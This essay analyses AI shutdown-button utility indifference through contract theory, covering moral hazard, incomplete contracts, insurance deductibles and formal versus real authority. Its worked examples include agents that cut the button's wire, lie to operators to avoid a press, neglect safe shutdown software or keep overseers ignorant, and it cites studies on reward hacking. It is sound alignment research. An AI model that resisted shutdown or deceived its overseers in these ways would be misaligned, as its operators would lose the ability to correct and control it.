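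Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, another economist, gave the reviewers a counterexample. A principal rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that capturing it is the only way. If the AI knows of a chemical reaction that also works but would indirectly kill everyone, the principal has given it an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly. Carlier and Davidson add that these models cannot settle the real disagreement over whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action.

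Designers do overlook actions a system can take. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

The models' results also depend heavily on details. Carlier and Davidson quote a statement in the textbook *Contract Theory* that very few general results exist about the best contract, even for basic moral hazard. In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll similarly complains that the best contract in a standard model can have strange features, such as lower pay for higher output. This is a good reason to distrust any general estimate of how much AI agents will cost their principals. It matters less for the shutdown button, because all these models share the incentive constraint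 and differ in which contract satisfies it at the lowest cost.

Finally, most of the models assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson find this plausible while AIs are about as smart as people, or if powerful AIs do the enforcing, but not if an AI quickly becomes too powerful to punish. Some economists study contracts that hold because both parties want to keep working together, but an AI that police and armies could not restrain would probably have little to gain from such a contract. Carlier and Davidson also argue that people would stop using AIs if they could not enforce contracts with them. A commenter doubted this, because an AI might behave well until it no longer needed to, or might be useful enough that people put up with the losses.

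### Hanson's answers and the self-enforcing contract

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence and had only said where the burden of argument lies. He also thought the complaint about assumptions was too general, since critics could make it against any theory in any field.

Hanson gave a more specific answer in a comment reproduced on the Alignment Forum in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*. He argues that real principals are already unaware of many things their agents can do, and that economists would have had good reason to build better models if those without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the existing models must believe either that unawareness of AI is different in kind or scale, or that models of unawareness would be a real contribution. When told that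 such models yield only obvious conclusions, he replied that the same is true of supply and demand.

One reviewer accepted that the older scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale and that this counts against the scenario, but added that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce unawareness on that scale.

Another commenter questioned the point about enforcement, arguing that people will probably delegate to AIs by setting what motivates them, as programmers already do when they write software, rather than by drafting legal contracts. The AI's motivation would then be the contract, and it would need no outside enforcement because the AI acts on its motivation and has a reason to keep it from being changed. The reviewers agreed that enforceability would not be a problem by default.

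This answer is strong for ordinary goals, but shutdown neglect makes it fail for the shutdown clause. An agent with the correction term protects the part of its contract that requires it to pursue U_N but neglects the part that requires it to stop. The commenter also acknowledged that an AI might rewrite its contract if the contract were a program too complicated for people to understand.

### Models of principals who know less

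Some contract theorists had already dropped the assumption that principals know every action the agent can take. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst possible result. The best contract by this standard pays the agent a fixed share of output.

In an example from *Robust Incentives for Effort*, the agent has a known action that produces 90 on average and costs the agent 10 in effort. If the agent is paid a third of output, it expects 30 − 10 = 20 from this action, so it will choose an unforeseen action only if that is also worth at least 20 to it. The principal keeps two thirds of output, twice the agent's pay, so it can count on at least 40.

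Carroll's guarantee covers unforeseen actions only if output never falls below zero, so it does not protect the principal from unforeseen catastrophes. Suppose an unforeseen action costs the agent nothing and produces 180 half the time but destroys 1,000 the other half. Because the agent's pay cannot fall below zero, it expects to earn 30 and chooses the action. The principal keeps 120 in the good case and bears the whole loss in the bad one, for an average loss of 440. The guarantee also requires output that the principal can measure, but people want a shutdown button because they may have measured the wrong thing.

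Like Carroll's approach, the correction term does not require a list of the agent's possible actions. Carroll ties the agent's payoff to the principal's, while the correction term makes the agent's payoff the same whether or not someone presses the button. Antic and Georgiadis (2022), in *Robust Contracts*, also avoid needing a list, by using data on how the agent responded to earlier contracts.

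*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) models an agent who knows more about the available actions than the principal does. The principal pays no wages and controls the agent by deciding which actions to permit. The agent always wants a higher action than the principal does, such as a more expensive product, so a fully informed principal would set a cap. Under some conditions, the agent does best by hiding the options around that cap. The principal must then set the cap either too low to make use of the agent's knowledge or higher than it otherwise would, and it chooses the higher cap.

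That conclusion is not obvious from the assumptions, which supports Hanson's view that such models are worth building. Auster and Pavoni also found some evidence for the conclusion in a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable customers received shorter menus of products, which they perceived as more extreme.

Auster and Pavoni note that a principal who lists forbidden actions, instead of permitted ones, is exposed to any action missing from the list. Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for deception for much the same reason. But a list of permitted actions works only if the agent cannot go beyond it. Carlier and Davidson had already made this objection to economic models of delegation, which they compare to confining an AI in a box and assuming it cannot get out.

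These models weaken the 2020 review's conclusion that economists can learn little by studying principals who don't know every action. The review's finding about ability has held up better. Auster and Pavoni report that most work on unawareness in contracts still makes the agent the less aware party. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) is another exception, in which the principal is unaware of some of the agent's possible types, which the agent can choose to reveal. But in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which presents its subject as relevant to human-AI cooperation, the principal knows how the world works and the agent has the wrong model. None of these models includes an agent that can overpower its principal.

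### A designer who writes the preferences

The debate was about how much harm AI agents might do. Whether indifference is an ordinary incentive constraint also depends on the formal differences between the 2015 model and economists' models. The first difference is who decides what the agent wants.

Economists take the agent's preferences as given, whereas the programmers in the 2015 model write them. If Myerson's investors could write the manager's preferences, they would make the manager care only about the project's success. The manager would then be careful without any wage, because care doubles the chance of success, and the investors would need no deposit and pay no rent.

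The trade-off between good conduct and the agent's rent, which is central to contract theory, no longer applies. But the incentive constraint still limits what the programmers can write. If they make running worth 100 and shutdown worth 0, the agent has a reason to tamper, even though they were free to choose other numbers. The programmers cannot avoid this constraint by writing the right goals from the start, because the model assumes that U_N is a first attempt and may be wrong.

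Some recent work on contracts for AI also treats preferences as partly designed. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), designers can influence how much an AI assistant values future rewards by deciding whether its identity continues over time. In a 2023 paper whose abstract appears in the comments on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson deny that training can remove an agent's conflict with its principal by imposing the desired utility function.

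### Compensation that costs nothing

Investors pay the manager's entire wage, which is why Myerson's investors would turn down a worthwhile project if the manager had no deposit to forfeit. The correction term that makes an AI indifferent to shutdown involves no payment, so designers never have to abandon a good project because good conduct is too expensive to secure.

The amount of compensation still affects the agent's behavior. Soares and colleagues point out that adding a constant to U_S does not change how it ranks outcomes, so an agent with U_S alone would act as before. Once the programmers combine U_S with U_N, the constant determines whether the agent would rather be running or shut down. Compensation therefore still has an upper limit, though expense is no longer the reason for it.

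The resources an incentive requires matter again when designers offer an AI something real. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace the wage in economic models. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs what they want when this takes few resources, so that getting around their developers is no longer the best way to obtain it. This proposal is closer to an ordinary wage than utility indifference is, because developers accept preferences that nobody intended and use resources to satisfy them.

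### No type to report

An employer who wants workers to accept dismissal might promise to pay each of them what the job is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 100 to some and 1,000 to others, and only the workers know which. If the employer pays whatever they claim, they will all claim 1,000. If the employer offers everyone 100, those who value the job at 1,000 will resist dismissal. Much of mechanism design is about this dilemma and the extra pay, called an information rent, that the agent can collect because of it.

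The indifferent agent may also know better than its designers how much continuing to run is worth, but they don't need it to report that value. The correction term uses the agent's own expectations, so compensation rises from 100 to 1,000 when the agent wins the lottery. If the programmers had to rely on the agent's report to set the compensation, the agent would have the same reason to exaggerate as the workers.

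If the agent makes no reports, the economic results about truthful reporting don't apply. These include information rents, the menus of contracts that economists use to separate types, and the honesty part of the revelation principle. The obedience part still applies, because an agent with nothing to report can tamper in secret.

### Removing the motive instead of outbidding it

A well-paid manager still wants the private benefits worth 30 and takes care only because the wage outweighs them. Soares and colleagues instead aim for an AI that never has an incentive to resist its creators. They compare offsetting such an incentive to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which a sensible engineer would not do. They also consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot.

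The incentive constraint does not distinguish between the two, because it depends only on the agent's net gain. The difference appears when the agent finds a new option. Suppose running is worth 100, shutdown is worth 90, and the only known way to tamper lowers both payoffs by 2 and makes a press of the shutdown button 20 percentage points less likely. The agent gains nothing by tampering, since 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0. If it then finds a trick that reduces the chance of a press by the same amount but lowers both payoffs by only 0.1, it gains 1.9 and tampers. If shutdown were also worth 100, the same trick would leave the agent 0.1 worse off. Any trick that lowers both payoffs and otherwise only changes the chance of a press would then be a loss, so the agent would have no reason to look for one.

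This makes it less useful to calculate how large a reward must be, as economists do, or to monitor more closely, as they usually advise. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), for example, a customer can eliminate moral hazard by inspecting which model an AI provider has used, if inspection is affordable and reveals the answer. Inspection stops the provider from acting on its motive to use a cheaper model, but doesn't remove the motive. An agent that is truly indifferent to the shutdown button, by contrast, has no motive to affect whether it is pressed.

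Myerson's warning about agents with no stake in the result still applies, because an AI that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working.

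## The view that shutdown is the renegotiation of an incomplete contract

In 2018, before that debate began, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that AI researchers learn from a different branch of economics, the theory of incomplete contracts. No contract covers every case, and the theory studies what the parties do when they reach a case their contract doesn't cover. Designers want a shutdown button for cases they failed to foresee, so pressing it resembles an attempt to renegotiate.

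### Misspecified rewards and incomplete contracts

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that formal models assumed complete contracts until he and Sanford Grossman took up the question in 1983, although lawyers had long known that real contracts are ambiguous and omit important things. For example, a farmer may promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

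Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who give this example, argue that reward functions have the same kind of gap. OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such failures routine and largely unavoidable, because most of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to rewards. Neither lawyers nor AI designers can think of everything, and both save effort by leaving things out. A contract cannot depend on facts a court cannot verify, and a reward cannot depend on things that no known method can teach a system. Some parties also leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, and designers may similarly release an AI and plan to revise its reward function later, but this works only if the AI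 allows the revision.

As in the off-switch game, the conflict between an AI and people comes from flaws in the AI's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it scores well on its stated reward but serves people poorly, as the boat-racing system did. A strongly strategic system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The agent in the 2015 shutdown model is strongly strategic.

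For weakly strategic systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on established results about ownership and agents with several tasks. When a contract cannot specify the agent's most important decisions, the best solution may be to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of those decisions. The equivalent for an AI is to give it people's true utility function. Nobody can write that function down, but designers could move toward it by, for example, rewarding a photo-tagging system for the social network's revenue and reputation as well as for its tags. The lessons that concern shutdown are those for strongly strategic systems, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call more speculative.

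### Buying out an agent's old goals

Hart explains renegotiation with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract for coal but cannot list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, which costs more to produce, and the contract does not cover ash. The mine's owner may decide whatever the contract leaves open, a power Hart calls the residual control right. The plant's owner therefore has to pay for the change, and has no good alternative because coal from elsewhere is expensive to transport. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

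Suppose the mine earns 100 from high-ash coal and 80 from low-ash coal, and the plant would gain 50 from the switch. The mine will accept any payment of at least 20, and the plant will pay up to 50. If the contract had promised low-ash coal, the plant would owe nothing extra. Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, calls the outcome without a new agreement the status quo point of the renegotiation, which depends on the first contract and on who holds the residual control right.

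Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may have to "buy out" a strongly strategic AI when they discover a better reward function than the original. If the AI can keep itself running, and running is worth 100 to it, it will accept shutdown only if shutdown is worth at least 100 to it too. Utility indifference makes shutdown worth exactly 100, so the AI gets no share of what people gain from the correction.

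A party that expects a buyout can also invest beforehand to raise the payment it can demand. Suppose the mine spends 10 on machinery that raises its profit from high-ash coal to 120. It will now refuse any payment below 40. If the plant pays 40, the machinery stands idle, yet the mine is 10 better off for having bought it. If the machinery had raised the profit to 150, the mine would have wanted at least 70, and the plant would have given up on cleaner coal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect an AI's first reward function to create similar incentives to act early and raise the compensation needed for a later change. They advise designers to plan for this when writing that function, but give no method beyond noting that an AI uncertain about its reward may welcome human input.

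The correction term already prevents some of this. The mine's machinery can keep the plant from switching only because the plant would have to pay compensation. Compensation in a utility function takes no money from the operators, so raising it from 100 to 150 does not deter them from pressing the button. The agent also cannot bluff, but it can still raise its compensation by making its continued operation more valuable.

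### When the agent raises its own compensation

Suppose the agent runs a factory and can add a production line that raises the value of staying on from 100 to 150. Its compensation for shutdown also rises to 150, so it remains indifferent to being shut down. If the new line costs nothing and the agent's goal is sound, this does no harm, because people get more output if they leave the agent on and lose nothing if they shut it down.

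Now suppose the line costs 30, which is lost whether or not anyone presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. The operators get output only if the agent keeps running, so the investment lowers their expected value from 0.5 × 100 = 50 to 0.5 × 150 − 30 = 45. The agent compares 100 with 150 − 30 = 120 and invests.

If p is the probability that the button is pressed, the line is worth building only if it costs less than (1 − p) × 50, but the agent builds it at any cost below 50. The agent therefore makes the wrong decision at costs between 25 and 50 when p is 50 percent, but only between 49.5 and 50 when p is 1 percent. The distortion hardly matters when operators will almost certainly leave the agent running, and it gets worse as shutdown becomes more likely.

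Legal scholars call this effect overreliance. When someone breaks a contract, courts usually award expectation damages, which put the injured party in the position they would have been in if the contract had been performed. *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance* (Eisenberg and McDonnell, 2002) retells a textbook example in which Yvonne hires Xavier to build a new restaurant by September 1 and must order the food beforehand. If Xavier finishes late, he must pay her lost profit, so she orders as much food as if he were certain to finish on time. An agent with the correction term likewise plans as though nobody will press the button (Theorem 5). Eisenberg and McDonnell trace the theory of overreliance to *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (Shavell, 1980).

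In their equations, Yvonne orders the right amount only if her damages do not depend on how much she orders. For the AI, this would mean fixing the compensation at 100, whatever the agent builds. With the same cost of 30 and 50 percent chance of a button press, the possibilities are as follows.

| Compensation after a press | Agent expects without the new line | Agent expects with it | Loss from a press once the line exists |
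|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 | 150 |
| Fixed at 100 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| Equal to the value of running | 100 | 120 | 0 |

With fixed compensation, the agent leaves the line unbuilt, as the operators would want. But this result depends on the agent not tampering with the button. If it can prevent a press by cutting the wire at a cost of 2, it expects 150 − 30 − 2 = 118 from building the line and cutting the wire, so it does both. The designer has to choose between compensation that encourages some wasteful investment and compensation that gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Contract law involves a similar choice between errors. William Rogerson found in *Efficient Reliance and Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1984) that parties invest too little without enforceable contracts and too much under three common measures of damages.

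Eisenberg and McDonnell think that overreliance is rare. They argue that it cannot occur in most cases, that damages in practice do not fully insure the injured party, and that a better rule would almost certainly cost more than it saved. Their point about insurance does not apply to shutdown, because the correction term is designed to compensate the agent in full.

Damages also restrain the party that breaks the contract. In the model in *On the Design of Contracts and Remedies for Breach* (Shavell 1981), a seller who must pay the buyer the full value of the goods will fail to deliver only if production costs more than that value, which is when a complete contract would have excused the seller anyway. The correction term does not restrain the operators in this way, because they owe no damages when they shut down a useful agent. That suits designers who want the button to be easy to press,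 but nothing in the arrangement makes the operators weigh what they lose by pressing it.

### Formal and real authority

The button gives operators the right to stop the agent, but they also need to know when to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent investigate a set of projects that look identical at first. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing, and more effort makes learning more likely. Some projects are so bad that neither party wants to choose one without information.

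If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks the option she likes best. If only the agent learns them, he proposes the option he likes best, and she approves it because it is better for her on average than doing nothing. He then has real authority, although she could have refused.

Let E be the probability that the principal is informed, e the probability that the agent is, b the agent's benefit from his favorite project, and g(e) the cost of his effort. The agent increases his effort until

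(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. His knowledge affects the choice only when the principal has none, so he makes less effort if she is likely to be informed.

For example, suppose the principal's favorite project is worth 100 to her and the agent's favorite is worth 90 to her on average. If she never intervened, the agent would learn the payoffs 80 percent of the time, and this figure falls in proportion as she becomes better informed. Her expected payoffs, leaving out the cost of her own effort, are as follows.

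| Chance that the principal is informed | Chance that the agent is informed | Principal's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 72 |
| 25% | 60% | 65.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 68 |
| 75% | 20% | 79.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

A principal who is informed a quarter or half of the time does worse than one who is never informed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw attention to this paradox, which arises because a principal who stays uninformed can credibly commit not to intervene. They infer that a strategic AI's behavior may depend on what it believes its overseers know, as well as on how often they have intervened before.

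This result applies to decisions that call for judgment. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring, in which both parties know beforehand that certain acts, such as embezzlement, are wrong, and closer checks make the agent behave better. Shutdown works like monitoring if operators press the button only when the AI does something plainly forbidden, and better-informed operators should then improve its conduct. If they also press it when they disagree with the AI's plans, the AI has less reason to work out good ones.

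An agent with the correction term would keep its initiative, because after a press it receives what it expected from its own project. Learning about projects is therefore worth as much to it as if nobody could intervene. In the example, it would still learn the payoffs 80 percent of the time, and a principal who is informed half the time would expect 50 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 90 = 86 instead of 68. The agent's disregard for shutdown, which led it to build the wasteful production line, helps the principal here.

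Indifference helps an overseer less if she can shut the agent down but lacks its knowledge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal usually approves what the agent proposes, and she is less informed when she supervises many agents or must decide quickly. The agent may also withhold information that would help her investigate. He does so when his chance of being informed is greater than the fraction of his preferred project's benefit that he would get from hers. If that chance is 60 percent, he helps her only if her project would give him more than 60 percent of what his own would. An AI that gets nothing from being shut down therefore has a reason to keep its overseer ignorant. With the correction term, it neither loses nor gains by explaining its plans, so it will not explain them if doing so leaves it even slightly worse off.

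If the principal knows that one of the serious projects would harm her, she can do better than approve blindly. Aghion and Tirole note that she can refuse every proposal until the agent proves that his is not the harmful one. An overseer could similarly use a shutdown button to stop the AI unless it shows that its plan is safe. This works only if the overseer can check the proof. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly argues that human approval risks becoming a formality unless the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. The software may also decide which options people see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to software of this kind, which can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign off.

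A button that stops an agent already at work is closest to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking first, and the principal intervenes only when letting the agent continue would cost more than stopping it. If stopping a factory costs 40, its owners will tolerate any mistake they expect to cost less than 40. Contingent delegation preserves more of the agent's initiative than requiring prior approval would, but it gives the principal less control.

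### From analogy to experiments

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield prove no theorem about shutdown. They don't calculate how large a buyout would have to be or identify an initial reward function that would keep it small, and they acknowledge that people and machines don't bargain over rewards as the parties to a contract do. The models they borrow from also assume more favorable conditions than a powerful AI would present. Hart explains that he and his co-authors assumed that both parties can see what the contract left out and will then bargain to an efficient result, but a very capable AI may see gaps that its operators miss.

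Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's own main proposal comes from law. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because courts, customs and conscience supply the missing term. They want AI systems that can work out such unwritten terms and give them weight. Such an AI might treat stopping on request as an implied part of its job, without a buyout, but they leave open how to build one.

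Other researchers have since applied the theory to AI, mostly to questions other than shutdown. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes its implications for language models as underexplored. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) combines it with the theory of agents with several tasks to explain why AI systems exploit flaws in their evaluations. *Delegation Rights* (2026) examines whether users or online platforms should control the AI agents that act on users' accounts, and how that choice affects investment. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the work on authority to organizations that continuously adjust how much they let an AI decide.

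In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond to contracts that the other side can escape, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol playing a buyer and a seller. The seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Without a contract, the buyer could then offer next to nothing, because the seller had nobody else to sell to. Some contracts gave the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000. When that was the only way to buy, the seller adapted the product in all 288 games. When the buyer could let the option lapse and make a lower offer, the seller never adapted it. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same kind of contract, human sellers were more trusting and invested in 67 percent of pairs.

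Theorists had expected renegotiation to weaken contracts in this way. Hart and John Moore concluded in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) that the parties' freedom to discard a contract severely limits the revisions they can build into it. Yao and colleagues gave the models complete rules and payoffs for a single game, so their results show how the models reason about stated incentives, not whether they would resist shutdown. The results do suggest that a buyout with real resources would have to be binding. A developer who promised an AI computing power in return for accepting shutdown could, like the buyer, withhold it once the AI had stopped. The correction term avoids this problem because it needs no enforcer.

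## Whether the failures of indifference were already known as moral hazard and manipulation

Soares and colleagues proved that the correction term has two faults, shutdown neglect and managing the news. Economists already knew the first from insurance. The second closely resembles, but is not identical to, a problem studied in research on markets that advise decision makers.

### Why the indifferent agent neglects shutdown

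Let v_N be the normal utility the agent expects after a given first action if nobody presses the button, and v_S the shutdown utility it expects after the same action if somebody does. By Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone. Theorem 6 follows, which states that if one action has a v_N higher by ε and another has a v_S higher by δ, the agent takes the one with the higher v_N, however small ε is and however large δ is.

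Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but it won't if this takes any extra time or computing power.

Suppose the project is worth 100 with ordinary software and 99 with the safe version. Shutdown utility is 0 if the machines stop and −100 if they keep going. With the safe software, the correction term is 99 − 0 = 99, so the agent gets 0 + 99 = 99 after a press. With the ordinary software, the term is 100 − (−100) = 200, so the agent gets −100 + 200 = 100. The −100 meant to penalize runaway machines also adds 100 to the correction term, so the penalty cancels out.

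Soares and colleagues consider this fault harder to fix than managing the news, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the technique. They also see no easy way to specify how many resources the agent should devote to its shutdown mechanism. An agent told to preserve the mechanism no matter what might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking it. They report that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this fault but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

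Indifference methods are sometimes meant to make an agent ignore a possibility, a goal that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They compare an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one that gets the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds. Likewise, an indifferent agent that values money would accept a penny now in return for owing a million if someone presses its shutdown button.

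### The fully insured homeowner

A homeowner with full fire insurance is in much the same position. Parra and Winter (2023) write in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that the term "moral hazard" came from the insurance industry, where it became common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They credit Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article with pioneering the economic analysis of moral hazard and name Mark Pauly's 1968 article as another important early contribution.

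Suppose a fire would cost the homeowner 100, and taking care costs 1 and lowers the chance of a fire from 10 to 5 percent. Without insurance, care reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5, so it is worth the cost. With full insurance, the homeowner loses nothing in a fire and saves 1 by not taking care. With a deductible, the homeowner pays the first part of any loss. Care then saves an expected 5 percent of the deductible, so a deductible of 20 or more makes care worthwhile again.

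Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analyzes insurance both when the insurer can observe the customer's care and when it can't. Shavell assumed that all customers are identical, which separates the problem of carelessness from the problem of hidden differences between customers, according to Healthcare Economist's *On moral hazard and insurance* (2006).

Theorem 6 corresponds to the case of full insurance. The button press corresponds to the fire, and the correction term to a policy that covers the whole loss. Just as the agent considers only v_N, the homeowner considers only the cost of care and would not spend 1 to protect a house worth a million. The claim of rediscovery is therefore right about shutdown neglect, because economists already had the result that the 2015 paper proved.

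The two cases differ in who is harmed by the carelessness. In the model that Parra and Winter use, competing insurers foresee how careful their customers will be and set premiums to match. Customers therefore pay for their own carelessness in advance, and they are better off with a policy that gives them a reason to be careful. The indifferent agent pays no premium, and if its machines keep running after a shutdown, the harm falls on other people.

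### Why a deductible would not fix the button

Parra and Winter show that full insurance is never optimal when care affects the loss and the insurer can't observe that care. If the insurer reduces coverage slightly, the homeowner takes more care, and the benefit outweighs the almost negligible harm of bearing a very small risk. By this reasoning, designers should compensate the agent for slightly less than it loses in a shutdown.

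A deductible would not make the agent maintain its shutdown mechanism. Deductibles encourage care that prevents accidents, but the agent's safe software doesn't prevent a press of the button. It limits the damage when one comes, as sprinklers do in a fire. Suppose a sprinkler system costs 1 and reduces the damage from a fire from 100 to 50, and the chance of a fire is 10 percent. A homeowner with a deductible of 20 pays 20 after any fire, with or without sprinklers, and so doesn't install them. A homeowner who instead pays a fifth of every loss would pay 20 after a fire without sprinklers and 10 with them. The expected saving is 1, just enough to cover the cost of the sprinklers.

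Holmström showed in 1979 that a deductible is best when care affects only the chance of an accident. Parra and Winter report nearly the opposite when care affects only the size of the loss. The best policy then covers small losses in full and larger ones in part. They acknowledge that insurers don't sell such policies, and conclude only that deductibles work badly in this case.

A deductible on the correction term would also do harm. If the designers subtract a fixed amount D from the agent's compensation, and p is the chance of a press, the agent maximizes

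v_N − pD

This expression still leaves out shutdown utility, so the agent neglects the shutdown mechanism as before. But it now gains by making a press of the shutdown button less likely. An insurer wants its customers to prevent fires, whereas designers don't want the agent to prevent presses.

To make the agent care about v_S, the designers could replace the penalty part of the correction term with a constant, K. Soares and colleagues don't consider this change, but its effect takes one line to work out. After a press the agent expects v_S + v_N − K, so overall it expects

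(1 − p)v_N + p(v_S + v_N − K) = v_N + p(v_S − K)

Some insurance already works this way. Parra and Winter discuss credit cards that insure travelers against delayed baggage. The insurer can't tell how much a particular traveler loses from a delay, so the best it can offer is a fixed payment. Because the payment doesn't depend on what is in the suitcase, travelers still have a good reason to carry essential items on board.

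In the construction example, suppose the chance of a button press is 10 percent, and the agent can also tell the operators a lie that lowers its normal utility by 0.5 and reduces the chance of a press to 5 percent. The agent then values its options as follows.

| Compensation after a press | Ordinary software | Ordinary software and lie | Safe software | Safe software and lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
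| Full correction term | 100 | 99.5 | 99 | 98.5 |
| Full correction term minus 20 | 98 | 98.5 | 97 | 97.5 |
| Constant penalty, K = 0 | 90 | 94.5 | 99 | 98.5 |
| Constant penalty, K = 20 | 88 | 93.5 | 97 | 97.5 |

With the full correction term, the agent is honest but neglects the safe software. With a deductible of 20, it neglects the software and also lies. With a constant penalty K of 0, the agent is honest and writes the safe software, as the designers want, because a clean shutdown is worth exactly 0 under U_S. With a penalty of 20, it writes the safe software but lies to avoid a press. If K is well below the value of a clean shutdown, the agent has a reason to provoke a shutdown.

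The designers have some room for error in setting K. The lie lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 and shifts the chance of a press by 0.05, so the agent stays honest as long as K is no more than 0.5/0.05 = 10 above v_S. This is the same tolerance, c/d, that applied to a fixed shutdown payoff. Unlike that payoff, the constant penalty doesn't need to change when the agent wins the lottery, because the bonus part of the correction term still follows v_N.

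But v_S can change too. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown command while constructing a building. Stopping the machines at once might endanger people nearby, and taking the building down might keep parts of the agent running for days. If a clean shutdown is worth 0 before construction begins and −20 when the building is half finished, a penalty of 0 becomes 20 too high, and the agent starts to lie.

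The constant penalty also motivates care only in proportion to the chance of a press. The agent loses 1 by writing the safe software and avoids a loss of 100 if the button is pressed, so it writes the software only if it thinks the chance of a press is above 1 percent. An agent confident of staying on would neglect its shutdown mechanism much as before.

Insurers often compromise by making customers bear part of a loss. If the agent bears a tenth of the difference between v_S and K, it breaks even on the safe software, and when K is 20 too high, the lie gains it only 0.1 instead of 1, before subtracting what it loses by lying. The lie is then no longer worthwhile if the agent loses 0.5 by telling it, but still is if the agent loses only 0.05. The economists' argument against full insurance fails for shutdown here, because leaving a homeowner with a very small risk does very little harm, while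 an agent with a very small stake in avoiding a press may still find a lie that loses it even less.

### The task that nobody rewards

Economists also recognize neglect as a problem in jobs with several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers who produce goods and also look after the machines they use. If the employer pays them by the piece, they may abuse the machines to produce more. Critics of paying teachers for test results similarly argue that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

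In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work is on time but not whether the contractor is courteous or attentive to detail. The job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into these unmeasured qualities. If the homeowner offers even a tiny bonus for speed, the contractor puts no effort into anything else, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. They assume that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and a contractor on a fixed wage doesn't mind dividing that effort however the homeowner wants.

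For the indifferent agent, U_N is the rewarded task and maintaining the shutdown mechanism is the unrewarded one. The structure is the same as in the economic problem, but the economic remedy depends on a human trait, a taste for work. Shrinking U_N doesn't help, because an agent that prefers 100 to 99 also prefers 1 to 0.99. Only removing U_N altogether would make the agent willing to divide its effort as instructed. But a utility maximizer has no taste for work, so it would then have no reason to do anything useful.

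Other remedies for the multitask problem look more promising. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can assign machine maintenance to a different worker. Similarly, developers could make people or a separate system responsible for the shutdown mechanism, although this is difficult if the agent writes its own software or builds its own successors. An employer can also forbid competing activities when performance is hard to measure. Developers could forbid the agent to build successors, if they could enforce the rule.

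A subsidy may be the most practical option. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a suggestion by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz that governments subsidize fire extinguishers, since insured homeowners have too little reason to buy them. In the construction example, operators could write the safe control software themselves and give it to the agent. If this saves the agent even a little time, the safe version has the higher v_N and the agent uses it. The subsidy has to cover all the extra work, because the agent won't do any of it.

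### When indifference is enough

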